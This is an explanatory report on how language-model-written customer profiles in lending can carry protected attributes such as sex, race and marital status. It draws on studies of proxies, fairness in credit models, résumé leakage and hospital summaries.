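In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis argues that regulators focus too much on a model's inputs. Gillis uses an imaginary lender with a machine-learning model and a well-known set of real mortgage applications from Boston, which has more than 40 variables for each applicant.

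Gillis first removed a protected attribute and tried to predict it from the remaining data. The AUC was 0.84 for whether the applicant was older or younger than the Boston-area median and 0.90 for marital status. Most of the inputs were ordinary mortgage variables, so a lender with data on shopping or phone use could probably predict these attributes more accurately. Dropping the sex or marital status column before a language model writes a profile leaves the model with the same kind of information.

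The finding mentioned earlier, that mortgage variables together predict race better than ZIP code does, comes from the same article. Its text gives an AUC of 0.86 for ZIP code and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, but these figures are probably swapped, because they contradict the article's conclusion and its description of the curves.

Gillis then predicted default without race, and again without race or the ten variables most correlated with it. The second model still gave minority applicants a higher median risk than white applicants. The gap shrank, but partly because a model with fewer variables distinguishes less between people and pushes everyone's prediction towards the middle.

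Gillis simulated the default rates in these exercises by fitting a model to the lenders' decisions to approve or reject applications, then adjusting its output to match published default statistics. Any prejudice in those decisions could therefore have affected the simulated defaults, so the size of the racial gap in predicted risk is weak evidence about real borrowers. The results for age and marital status don't have this problem because they use no default data.

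Removing the column can also widen a gap. In Gillis's example, ability is equally common in two groups, and able people default less. The lender can see who went to college but not who is able, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Having or lacking a degree therefore indicates something different about ability in each group.

In an invented example, each group has 1,000 able people, who default 5% of the time, and 1,000 less able people, who default 15% of the time. Among the majority, 800 of the able and 200 of the less able went to college. Discrimination halves those numbers for the minority, to 400 and 100.

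| | Went to college | Did not | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, actual default rate | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| Minority, actual default rate | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Blind model's prediction | 7% | 11.8% | – |

The two groups are equally risky, and a model given each applicant's group would predict an average default rate of 10% for both. The blind model predicts 10.6% for the minority and 9.4% for the majority, because three-quarters of the minority have no degree, compared with half of the majority. Coots and colleagues found a real case of this kind in their audit of online loans, where a model without access to gender overestimated the risk of lending to women.

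According to Gillis, including the protected attribute can narrow or widen the gap, and nobody can tell in advance which it will do. If the attribute has a direct relationship with default, including it will probably widen the gap. It's questionable whether a US lender could lawfully include race to shrink a gap, although several scholars have recently argued that the law permits more than people usually assume.

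The effect of collecting more data depends on why the attribute predicts default. Race may predict default only because it correlates with something the lender can't observe, such as wealth. As the lender's data on wealth improve, race adds less, and c in the formula shrinks towards zero. Other attributes could affect repayment more directly. Gillis gives the example of income from public assistance, which may help predict a borrower's future income. In that case c stays the same, while better data make the attribute easier to reconstruct. With enough data, a blind model would make the same predictions as one that uses the attribute, so removing the column would have no effect.

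### More flexible models

Lenders have been replacing simple formulas with machine learning, which can find curved relationships and combinations of variables that a weighted sum misses. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to compare default predictions from traditional and machine-learning models. They distinguish two ways better technology could affect racial groups differently.

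In triangulation, the model combines permitted variables to reconstruct the excluded attribute, as in Gillis's predictions of marital status. Flexibility can also change a group's predicted risk. Suppose risk rises gradually as income falls to $30,000, and steeply below that. A straight line will understate the risk of the poorest applicants, and a flexible model will correct the mistake. If one group has more people below $30,000, its average predicted risk will rise under the flexible model, even if race makes no difference at any given income and the model could not be used to predict anyone's race.

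According to Gillis, Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning would give more borrowers access to credit and slightly narrow the racial gaps in acceptance rates. But it would also widen the gaps in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. An auditor would therefore report an improvement after checking only approvals, but a worsening after checking only interest rates. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mainly to the models' flexibility, so removing proxies would do little to narrow them.

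Gillis's hypothetical lender shows the same mechanism on a smaller scale. A simple regression on four loan variables, such as debt relative to income, produced predictions that were fairly close together. A more flexible model using every variable except race spread them out, so differences between applicants could lead to larger differences in price. Gillis adds that the effect on welfare is unclear, because a lender that can measure risk more precisely may accept people it used to turn away, though at a higher price.

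### Is every remaining gap the work of proxies?

Removing the protected column doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. The district example proves this, and the credit scores in the Federal Reserve data show it on a national scale. Any remaining gap isn't necessarily due to proxies, because groups can also differ in what the lender is legitimately measuring.

In the district example, the blind model's average predictions for the two groups differ by 4.2 points. Proxying accounts for 1.8 points of that difference. The other 2.4 points would remain in a model that treated everyone as a member of the same group, because a larger share of group 1 lives in a district where both groups default more often. In the Federal Reserve data, proxying accounted for almost none of the difference between Black and white people's scores. An auditor therefore needs to separate these two parts of a gap before reporting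 it as evidence of a proxy.

A real difference in measured risk may still be the result of discrimination. Gillis distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is through what Gillis calls a "biased world" input. If employers discriminate against women, for example, women's incomes will be lower, and a lower income does make a loan harder to repay. No change to the coefficients will remove this bias, because the model predicts the risk correctly.

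The other kind is "biased measurement". A traditional credit score counts mortgage payments but usually not rent, so ten years of on-time rent may do nothing for a borrower's score. Minority borrowers are more likely to rent. The remedy is to add a column with the missing information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Gillis quotes, found that one lender's model using nontraditional data and machine learning approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower on the loans it approved.

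Recent immigrants present a similar problem. Their US credit histories are short whatever they did before they arrived, which lowers their scores. The Federal Reserve economists pointed out that, on average, foreign-born people repay better than native-born people with identical scores. The length of a credit history would pass a test for proxies of national origin if it predicted default both among immigrants and among everyone else, but a lender that relied on it would still underestimate how well immigrants repay.

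## How a customer's record becomes a written profile

After removing the protected column, a lender must decide how to present the rest of the row to the language model and how freely the model may write about it. The choices range from a plain list of fields to a short character sketch. A model with more freedom can omit more of the record and add more details that the record doesn't contain.

### One row in four forms

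The table shows four ways of writing out the row for the invented dental hygienist from the first section. The row records neither sex nor marital status.

| Form | The customer as text | Adds | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value list | Occupation: dental hygienist; annual income: $61,000; months at current address: 7; joint accounts closed, past 12 months: 2; card balance as share of limit: 38%; late payments, past 24 months: 1; frequent merchants: children's dance school, pharmacy, supermarket | Nothing | Nothing |
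| Fixed template | The occupation is dental hygienist. The annual income is $61,000. The number of months at the current address is 7. (And so on for every column.) | Only the template's own wording | Nothing, unless the template skips a column |
| Free description | This dental hygienist earns $61,000 and moved seven months ago. She uses just over a third of her card limit and has paid late once in two years. She shops regularly at a pharmacy and pays for dance classes. | A sex | The closed joint accounts, the supermarket, and the fact that the dance school is for children |
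| Description with inferred traits | Recently separated parent of a school-age child, adjusting to life on one income. Careful with money. | A separation, a child of a certain age, a single income, a temperament | The occupation, the late payment and every figure |

A key-value list copies the row exactly, but a language model can still infer more from it than a conventional scoring model would learn from the same data. A scoring model often receives a merchant as a code number and has to learn from past records what its customers have in common, whereas a language model can make a good guess from the words "children's dance school".

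Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, trained a small language model at the card company Visa on billions of payment records written out in fixed layouts. The records contained no personally identifiable information, as Visa defines it, but they did give merchants' names in place of ID numbers, with more than 50 million different names in all. At the same rate of false alarms, the model caught 38.3% of the rare events it was meant to detect, compared with 37.5% for Visa's production model. Visa does not disclose what the events were, and the researchers tested the model on stored data, not live payments.

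With a template, a person writes the sentences once and software fills in the values. Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022), in *TabLLM*, compared several forms of serialization on nine public datasets, asking a language model to make predictions from each. When the model had seen no training examples, sentences of the form "The age is 42" worked better than a list, but the advantage had disappeared by the time it had seen eight. (The format can also change a model's loan decisions, as a later section describes.)

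Whoever writes a template still chooses how to word and order the information. Hegselmann and colleagues, for example, changed the entry "private" to "private sector employee". For a set of health insurance claims, they imitated a medical professional's style and opened each text with the patient's gender, age and race. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training*, a 2025 comparison of formats, describes sentences as highly readable but potentially ambiguous and heavily dependent on the template's design. An auditor can still read the template once and know how every profile will be worded.

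### What free description leaves out and makes up

Hegselmann and colleagues also let language models write the sentences. One was GPT-3, then a leading model, which received the whole list and an instruction to rewrite it as natural text. The models omitted some columns and invented some facts. For example, GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to one record. Even with many training examples, predictions based on these texts were never as accurate as those based on templates. Current models are far more capable, so these results don't show how often they would make such mistakes.

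One of the additions may have been a person's sex. The paper illustrates its method with a 42-year-old who has a master's degree and a gain of $594. The template version repeats those three facts, while both machine-written versions call the person "she". If the models weren't given the person's sex, they guessed it. But the example resembles the 1994 census data described earlier, which record sex, so the illustration may just omit that column.

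In *LATTE*, Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) measured omissions in descriptions of bank customers. At the Russian bank Sber, they calculated statistics from each customer's card transactions, such as the period covered and the main types of merchant, and had a language model summarize them in prose. They then used another model to extract the facts from 200 descriptions in each of three datasets, and compared those facts with the original statistics.

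The descriptions always mentioned the period covered and nearly always mentioned the share of days on which the customer was active. The customer's top merchant category reveals more about how a person lives, but the descriptions mentioned it only 25% to 38% of the time, depending on the dataset. When they did mention it, they were always correct.

This seems to have made the customers' gender harder to recover. A classifier that used only the descriptions predicted gender with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.88 for one that used a standard set of transaction statistics. Some of the information was probably lost before the model wrote anything, because its prompt contained only a short summary of each customer's transactions.

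### A bank's system for inferring traits

Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe a Japanese bank's marketing system that uses the freest of the four forms. Staff used to read individual customers' transactions and write short descriptions by hand, but they could do this only for a few selected audiences. The system now profiles tens of millions of customers. It plays no part in credit decisions.

Running a language model on every customer's history would cost roughly $10,000 to $100,000 at public prices, and the bank would have to pay again as new transactions came in. The model might also describe two similar customers in different words, which would make it hard to find both with one search. The system therefore uses the model to infer what a type of transaction suggests about the people who make it. At the bank, each type, or "pattern", consists of the other party's name and whether the customer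 paid or received the money. About 50,000 patterns cover around 95% of all transactions, so the model has about 600 times fewer items to interpret than if it processed each customer separately.

The work has three phases:

1. **Resolve** works out who the other party is. The bank's records give names in a compressed Japanese script, which software matches to a register of companies. The language model decides whether it needs a web search to find out what a company does, and then rewrites the name as a plain description, such as a firm that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly. The system discards names that could belong to several companies, which reduces its coverage to 82.6% of transactions.

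2. **Profile** infers traits. For each pattern, the model fills in seven fixed fields, including occupation, student status and whether the person has children, and may answer "unknown". It also writes short phrases of its own and gives each a number from 0 to 1 for how widely it expects the phrase to apply to people with that pattern. For customers who pay the housekeeping firm, the top phrase described a busy parent in a two-income household, at about 0.45. For customers whom the firm pays, it described an employee of the firm, at about 0.50.

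3. **Tag** groups phrases with similar meanings and has the model name each group. This produced about 149 tags, such as "education-investing parent", and the number has grown with use. Each customer receives the tags that belong to their patterns, and marketers can search for customers by typing a description.

The researchers estimate that more than 99.9% of customers have at least one transaction that leads to a tag. Because the tags come from the transactions, a widower and a divorced mother who pay the same dance school get the same tags from those payments. The combination of tags from all their payments might still distinguish them, as the complex proxies described earlier can.

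### How much of the person survives

The bank's data are confidential, so Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured accuracy on a public dataset of Amazon purchases. It covers about 5,000 people in the United States from 2018 to 2022 and includes their survey answers. They built a database of traits from the purchases and compared what a language model could infer from the raw purchase history with what the database preserved.

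The test covered age, gender, income, education and moving house, along with ten yes-or-no answers on cigarettes, marijuana, alcohol, diabetes, wheelchair use, having a child, becoming pregnant, moving, losing a job and getting divorced. It did not cover race. The researchers excluded sexual orientation on ethical grounds. The system has no field for it, and they dropped the survey question about it.

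For gender, the macro-F1 score was 0.814 from the raw history and 0.794 from the database. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed and false cases, and gives each gender equal weight. The average error for age rose only from 8.2 years to 8.8. So the database preserved nearly everything the model could infer about gender from the purchases, whereas the descriptions at Sber lost much of it.

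The main reason may be that only one of the systems asked the model for gender. In the Amazon version, the model had to choose a likely gender for each pattern or answer "unknown", and the researchers took the most common choice across a person's purchases. The score of 0.794 therefore measures how well a model can infer gender when asked, not how much its prose reveals. The seven fixed fields at the Japanese bank don't include gender, so the figure may not apply there.

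The yes-or-no answers reveal more about the text itself because the researchers also tested the tags without the fixed fields. The table gives the AUC for six of the ten.

| Survey answer | Raw history | Tags only | Tags and fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant | 0.816 | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Had a child | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.743 |
| Uses a wheelchair | 0.715 | 0.675 | 0.705 |
| Has diabetes | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.615 |
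| Got divorced | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.565 |
| Lost a job | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.517 |

The average AUC over all ten answers was 0.611 for both the raw history and the full database, and 0.593 for the tags alone. The tags still revealed a good deal about pregnancy, children and wheelchair use. In mortgage lending, the Fair Housing Act protects disabled people, pregnant women and families with children.

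Predictions of divorce and job loss were close to chance even from the raw history. But only 63 people in the test had divorced, and the 95% confidence interval for the full database was 0.48 to 0.65, so the tags could be modestly predictive of divorce even though the test was too small to confirm it. Amazon purchases are also less direct evidence of divorce than closed joint accounts.

The test has other limits. Everyone in the yes-or-no comparison had answered yes to at least one of the ten questions, so the scores might be different for the general population. The numbers that the model attached to its phrases were higher for people who used a wheelchair or had diabetes than for people who didn't, but they didn't reliably differ between people who were pregnant and people who weren't.

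### Text in credit prediction

Researchers have also used text to predict whether borrowers will repay. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the Canadian financial firm Wealthsimple, most literally turns a customer's record into writing. Credit bureaus store a person's history as long strings of codes. LendNova translates the codes for accounts, lenders' inquiries and debt collections into plain English, which the researchers call a "credit story". A language model trained on financial text then turns the story into numbers used to predict default.

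LendNova was developed on records of about a million Canadians and tested on predicting whether people who opened a credit card would fall 90 days behind, or have the debt written off, within 18 months. The bureau's own score had an AUC of about 0.8, and LendNova's was 3.63% lower. LendNova is attractive mainly because it cuts costs, since the lender no longer has to buy ready-made variables from the bureau.

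In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied 2,460 loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses in 2008 and 2009, each with a loan officer's written assessment of the borrower. In February 2023 they pasted each assessment into ChatGPT and asked for the factors that favored repayment and those that could lead to default. They then trained models to predict default from the bank's ordinary variables, with and without the officers' assessments and ChatGPT's responses.

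| Inputs to the model | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variables only | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| With the officer's text | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| With ChatGPT's version | 0.710 | 0.099 |

These figures are for the combination with the highest AUC. ChatGPT's version improved the overall ranking of borrowers but had a lower area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the borrowers flagged as risky default. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT brought out useful information but also softened the language, making risky and safe borrowers sound more alike. The comparison is fragile because only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, with about 18 of them in the test data.

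The rewriting also changed the content of the assessments. In one published example, the officer mentions the borrower's marketing experience and knowledge of the industry. ChatGPT's version omits both and credits the borrower with "a stable social status", which appears nowhere in the officer's text. The link between length and repayment also reversed. Officers wrote an average of 210 words about borrowers who went on to repay and 164 about those who defaulted, while ChatGPT wrote more about the defaulters.

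The effect of individual words also depended on who wrote them. "Repay" lowered the predicted risk when an officer wrote it and raised it when ChatGPT did. The 15 most influential words in ChatGPT's texts included "his". The researchers suspect that such words matter because of the words around them, and the Chinese pronoun can refer to people of either sex, so this doesn't show that the model used the customer's sex to predict risk. An auditor would still want to follow it up.

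### An explanation that reversed the reasons

US lenders have to give reasons when they deny credit, and a language model could write them. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, a 2026 study, distinguishes between having the model put a finished ranking of factors into words and having it try to work out the ranking itself.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked a more controlled kind of explanation. They trained a model to predict defaults, using a public dataset of 32,581 loans, and calculated how much each input raised or lowered a given prediction. They then gave a small language model the four largest effects and the applicant's details, and told it to explain the result in two or three sentences.

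The audited applicant was a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The default model estimated the risk at 94%, mostly because of the size of the loan. The explanation omitted this factor. It described the risk as "high due to their age, income, and home ownership status" and added that the venture raised it further. According to the calculated effects, home ownership status had raised the risk, but the applicant's age, income and purpose had all lowered it.

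The language model had received age, a protected attribute, as one of the applicant's details, not as one of the four effects. A loan officer who read the explanation would conclude that age had counted against the applicant, when it had helped slightly. An auditor would suspect the scoring model of age discrimination, although the error came from the language model's explanation.

Pratama and Tseng think the language model relied on general beliefs about credit, such as that ventures are risky. They stress that one case can't show how often this happens. Their model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a stronger one might well have copied the directions correctly. They recommend automatically checking that every explanation names only factors that were supplied, gives the correct direction for each, and includes the largest factor. If an explanation fails,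 they recommend that the lender use a fixed template instead.

### How far lenders have gone

Of these systems, LendNova seems the closest to being used in real decisions about consumers. Shamsi and colleagues mention its "commercial deployment" but give no details, and their published results come from historical records. LendNova also writes text for another model to read, rather than a profile for a loan officer.

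Other projects concern loans to businesses. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, a 2026 report, presents a prototype at Erste Bank that checks whether corporate loan paperwork complies with the bank's policies. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 paper, uses 8,400 reports on financial statements to test models meant to help human underwriters of small-business loans. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, reviewed 60 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describe the field in terms of existing texts, such as analysts' reports and company disclosures.

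None of these sources documents a lender that approves or rejects consumers based on a generated profile. That is weak evidence that no lender does, since banks have little reason to publish how they make credit decisions.

Profiles can affect borrowing even when lenders don't use them to decide whom to approve. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that using inferred traits to target advertising can lead to discrimination in who sees opportunities such as housing and jobs, and they hold whoever sets the targeting policy responsible. The same could happen with loans. If a bank used tags like "education-investing parent" to choose who saw a credit offer, the tags would influence who applied, but a comparison of approval rates would include only applicants.

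## How a written profile can carry a protected attribute

A profile can reveal an attribute that the lender removed from the row, such as sex, in four ways. The text can state the attribute outright. It can repeat a proxy from the row, such as an occupation. It can make explicit a conclusion that the row only suggested. Or its wording can vary with information that was given to the model that wrote it but not to the later reader, such as the customer's name.

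The table applies these routes to the invented dental hygienist.

| Route | Example | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the attribute | "She has paid late once" | Removing pronouns and other explicit words |
| Repeating a proxy | "A dental hygienist who pays a children's dance school" | Leaving those facts out |
| Spelling out an inference | "Recently separated" | Limiting the text to facts in the row |
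| Varying the wording | "Careful" for Laura but "disciplined" for Mark, from identical rows | Withholding the name from the writing model |

A single phrase can carry a protected attribute in more than one way. Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that the Japanese bank's marketing system has a tag for a "financially-literate middle-aged retail investor". The tag states an age group that the model had to infer, because the payment types it interprets contain no ages.

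### The limit on what a text can carry

Information theory sets an upper limit on what a text can reveal. Let A be the protected attribute, X the customer's row and T the text. The mutual information between A and X, written I(A; X), is how much knowing the row reduces uncertainty about the attribute, usually measured in bits. If half of a lender's customers are women, learning a customer's sex removes one bit of uncertainty.

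When the model writes from the row alone, the attribute can influence the text only through the row:

A → X → T

The data-processing inequality then applies:

I(A; T) ≤ I(A; X)

The text can't contain more information about the attribute than the row does. Two customers with identical rows get either the same text or texts drawn at random from the same distribution. Any difference between their texts is therefore due to chance and can't indicate which of them is a woman.

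The inequality holds even though a language model draws on a lot of general knowledge. Suppose a lender has 100 customers who are dental hygienists, 90 of them women, and the model writes "she" for all 100 because it has learned that most hygienists are women. The pronoun is wrong for ten customers, and it adds no information for a reader who can see the occupation and knows the same statistic.

A text can also contain much less information than the row, as the descriptions of Sber's customers probably did. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that a profile is safer than the row. A reader may be able to use information in the text that it couldn't extract from the row, and the model that wrote the profile may have had more data than the row the lender's scoring model uses.

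### Making information usable

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. With enough computation, anyone could decrypt the message, so it contains as much information as the plain text. In practice, people and machine-learning models can make predictions from the plain text but not from the encrypted version.

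Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to V, the set of models that a reader is able to use. Each model f in V looks at the row and gives a probability for each possible value of the attribute. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. A model that was certain and right pays nothing, and one that gave the truth a 50% chance pays one bit. Usable information is the reduction in the average penalty that the row makes possible:

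H_V(A | X) = the lowest average penalty that any model in V can achieve with the row

H_V(A) = the lowest average penalty without the row

I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | X)

If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, rewriting the data can increase the usable information.

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 customers, half of them women. Each customer's row lists one frequent merchant as a code number, and each of the 500 merchants has two customers. Half of the merchants are nail salons and half are barbers. Women make up 80% of the salons' customers and 20% of the barbers'. To avoid learning from coincidences, the lender's scoring model ignores any code with fewer than 50 customers. It therefore ignores every code and can't use any of them to infer sex.

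Now a language model looks up the codes and writes "nail salon" or "barber" in each profile. Each phrase appears in 500 profiles, so the same scoring model can learn that a customer with "nail salon" has an 80% chance of being a woman, compared with 20% for "barber". The average penalty falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the usable information is 0.28 bits. The AUC for predicting sex rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

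The codes already identified the shops, so the rewriting added no information about any customer. Xu and colleagues describe such cases as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies their measure to testing datasets, says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. This disagreement is about wording. The inequality limits what information the text contains, but a lender also needs to know what a particular reader can extract from it.

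How much bank transactions reveal about a person's gender can depend on how they are presented and what the reader knows about interpreting them. In *Financial Transaction Retrieval and Contextual Evidence for Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning*, Sakhno, Tomilov and colleagues (2026) had language models guess people's gender from a public dataset of transaction times, types and merchant category codes. They scored the guesses with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. One model scored 0.24 when it received the transactions as text, and 0.31 when it received a list of facts about each person's behavior with rules about what such facts tend to indicate.

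The improvement was not reliable. When the researchers also gave the model 16 labeled examples, the score with the facts and rules fell back to 0.24. Training made a larger difference. A smaller model scored 0.18 without help, 0.37 with facts and rules, and 0.53 after the researchers had trained it on explanations built from them. The people's transactions were the same throughout. (The rules came from other people's data, so they are general knowledge, like knowing that most hygienists are women.)

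A loan officer who spends a minute on each file may not connect two closed joint accounts with a recent change of address. A profile that describes the customer as "recently separated" gives the officer that inference and presents a probability as a fact. Perhaps 60% of customers with the same row are separated, while others have been widowed or have consolidated their accounts before moving. If all of them are described as "recently separated", the profiles contain less information about marital status than the rows, yet they are more likely to make a loan officer think about it.

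### A writer that sees more than the scorer

The limit changes if the writing model also receives something that the scoring model doesn't, such as a name or the protected column itself. Call this extra input Z. The inequality becomes:

I(A; T) ≤ I(A; X, Z)

The text can now reveal more about the attribute than X does. This could easily happen if a lender removes marital status from its scoring data but has a language model write profiles from the full customer file. If a profile describes someone as "managing alone since the divorce", and the lender gives the profile to the scoring model, that model again receives information about marital status.

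Extra inputs can also affect a profile's wording without adding facts. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have identical rows, so the rows contain no information about sex. The writing model also receives first names. It describes 70 of the women and 30 of the men as "careful with money", and everyone else as "financially disciplined". The lender then deletes the names.

| What the reader sees | Information about sex | AUC |
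|---|---|---|
| The row | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| The profile, with the name deleted | 0.12 bits | 0.7 |

Neither phrase refers to sex, and they mean nearly the same thing, so a person checking the profiles one at a time would find nothing to object to. The pattern appears only when someone compares many profiles, and a model trained on thousands of them could learn it without anyone intending it to.

A lender can close this route by withholding the extra inputs from the model that writes the profiles. The Japanese bank's system does this incidentally, because it interprets types of payment rather than individual customers.

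### Résumés that differed only in the name

The best evidence that a name can change a model's wording comes from hiring. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested this on German résumés. They randomly drew 30 of 3,542 completed questionnaires from a German job-matching service. The questionnaires covered skills, experience and preferences, but contained no names, ages, genders or ethnicities.

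The researchers then chose 40 full names, ten for each combination of male or female and German or Turkish. They used first names common among people born in 1985, made every applicant 40 years old, and paired men and women who shared a surname. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés, one for every combination of questionnaire and name. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers instructed all the models to fill in any missing details realistically and to include a short profile and part of a cover letter as well as the usual lists.

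Every questionnaire appeared with 20 male and 20 female names, so the qualifications contained no information about gender. If a classifier could recover gender from the finished résumés, that information must have come from the name.

Before testing for leakage, the researchers deleted the section with personal details and removed names from the rest of the text. German job titles often indicate gender, so they also replaced feminine forms with the standard ones, such as *Beraterin* (female consultant) with *Berater*. Where a title had separate male and female versions, such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman), they merged them into a combined form. They then removed very common words, such as articles, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms.

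The leakage classifier was deliberately simple. It saw only which words each résumé contained and how often, with more weight on rarer words, and it ignored any word that appeared in fewer than ten résumés. It was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questionnaires and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 30 different splits. These are the average results:

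| Writing model | Gender, accuracy | Gender, AUC | Ethnicity, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 0.503 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier needed only about five words on average. The most important was *Fachkraft*, a word for a specialist of either sex. It appeared more often in résumés with women's names, and the classifier selected it in all 30 runs for each of the three models in the table. In résumés with men's names, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, the male and female words for a specialist, which the researchers had merged into one form. Gemini tended to use *Profi*, short for "professional".

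The cleaning may have failed because it erased the difference between *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* unchanged. If the models usually called men *Fachmann* and women *Fachkraft*, and seldom used *Fachfrau*, the merged form still indicated a man and the neutral *Fachkraft* indicated a woman. Merging all three words would have removed this signal, but Gemini's *Profi* would have remained.

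Leininger and colleagues counted words from established lists of assertive and caring language and found no consistent difference between résumés with men's names and those with women's, so a search for stereotypes would have missed the problem. Qwen 3 8B did associate men with "sport" and "results-oriented", but for the other two models the strongest signals of gender were choices between near-synonyms.

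Ethnicity was much harder to recover. The few words the classifier selected had tiny weights, though some of them made sense. For example, GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed Turkish as the mother tongue of applicants with Turkish names. The largest Qwen model leaked the most, with an AUC of 0.579. A classifier that considered phrases or word order might have found more.

No questionnaire appeared in both the training data and the test data, but the same 40 names did. The classifier could therefore have predicted gender by learning the wording that went with particular names, rather than with men and women in general. The weak results for ethnicity make this less likely. Each name belonged to an ethnic group as well as a gender, so if the models had used distinctive wording for individual names, the classifier should have been able to recover ethnicity too.

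There are good reasons not to apply the AUC of 0.9 to bank profiles. German has many job titles with male, female and neutral forms, such as *Fachmann*, *Fachfrau* and *Fachkraft*, while English has few. A résumé with a cover letter gives a model more freedom than a short description of someone's finances, and the instruction to fill in missing details added to that freedom. The study used one prompt and 30 questionnaires from one service. The models were small and inexpensive, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Among the Qwen models, however, leakage did not consistently rise or fall with size, with an AUC of 0.683 for the smallest, 0.754 for the middle one and 0.686 for the largest.

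Leininger and colleagues also stress that leakage is not discrimination. They tested whether a classifier could recover gender, not whether an employer's screening system would use it or treat anyone worse because of it. They see leakage as a precondition for that kind of bias. They advise applicants to leave their names out when they ask a language model to write a résumé. Doing so would have removed the entire signal in this experiment.

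### Hospital summaries that seldom mentioned race

Withholding the name doesn't help when the facts reveal the attribute. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of hospital stays at a medical center in Boston. They removed the section that summarizes the stay from each patient's discharge notes and had a language model write it from the rest. Neither the instructions nor the notes included the race field from the patient's electronic record.

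They then trained a word-counting classifier on 20,000 of the generated summaries and tested it on 2,500 others, split equally among patients recorded as white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other. The classifier identified the recorded group 33.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, even though fewer than 1% of the summaries named a racial or ethnic group.

The model doesn't seem to have added the signal. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on summaries hospital staff had written, it was right 32.8% of the time. They suggest the clues were in the patients' other illnesses, medications, social history and patterns of care. A faithful summary has to repeat much of this, just as a faithful customer profile repeats the occupation and the merchants.

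The researchers also instructed the model to stay neutral and avoid cues about race. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, at 33.1%, but 46% of the summaries now contained words such as "race" or "racial identity", apparently because the model echoed its instructions. A lender that told a model to ignore sex could similarly get profiles that mention sex and still reveal it as much as before.

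Retraining the writing model had more effect but damaged the summaries. The training penalized the model whenever a second model could predict race from the first model's internal representation of the notes. After one of the stronger versions of this training, the classifier was right 28.7% of the time, but the summaries had lost most of their medical content. Their overlap with the medical concepts in the hospital's own summaries had fallen from 0.137 to 0.030, where 1 is a perfect match.

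A more complex classifier, which the researchers adapted from a model trained on clinical text, was right only 21.3% of the time on the same summaries. An auditor who used it alone would have concluded that almost no information about race remained, even though the word-counting classifier still found some. How much information an auditor can detect depends on the classifier, and a more complex one doesn't always detect more.

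The classifier's accuracy of 33.5% is well above chance, but it was still wrong about most patients. Its AUC, averaged across the five groups, was 0.65. The study took its race labels from hospital records, which can be incomplete or wrong. A bank's data might reveal more or less than medical notes do, since the bank's data contain fewer details about the body but more about where people live and shop.

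### Attributes that the model makes up

A language model can also assign someone an attribute without any evidence. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with 212 questions on everyday subjects, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before going on a cruise. The researchers had removed any question that hinted at who was asking, and they asked the models to infer that person's gender, race, social class and education, and whether they lived in a city. The right answer was always that the question didn't provide enough information.

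GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed the asker's personal attributes for nearly every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Some models were cautious about gender and race but not about other attributes; one inferred the asker's education in more than 95% of cases. Most guesses described a well-educated, well-off white man in a city. When models guessed that the asker was a woman, their explanations often referred to caring, empathy or planning.

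These guesses contain almost no information about real people, because the questions didn't contain any. If a model wrote "he" in every customer's profile, a leakage classifier would have an AUC of 0.5, the same as for a neutral set of profiles. But a loan officer would read every customer as a man. Audits therefore have to check which attributes the text states, including false ones, as well as test for leakage.

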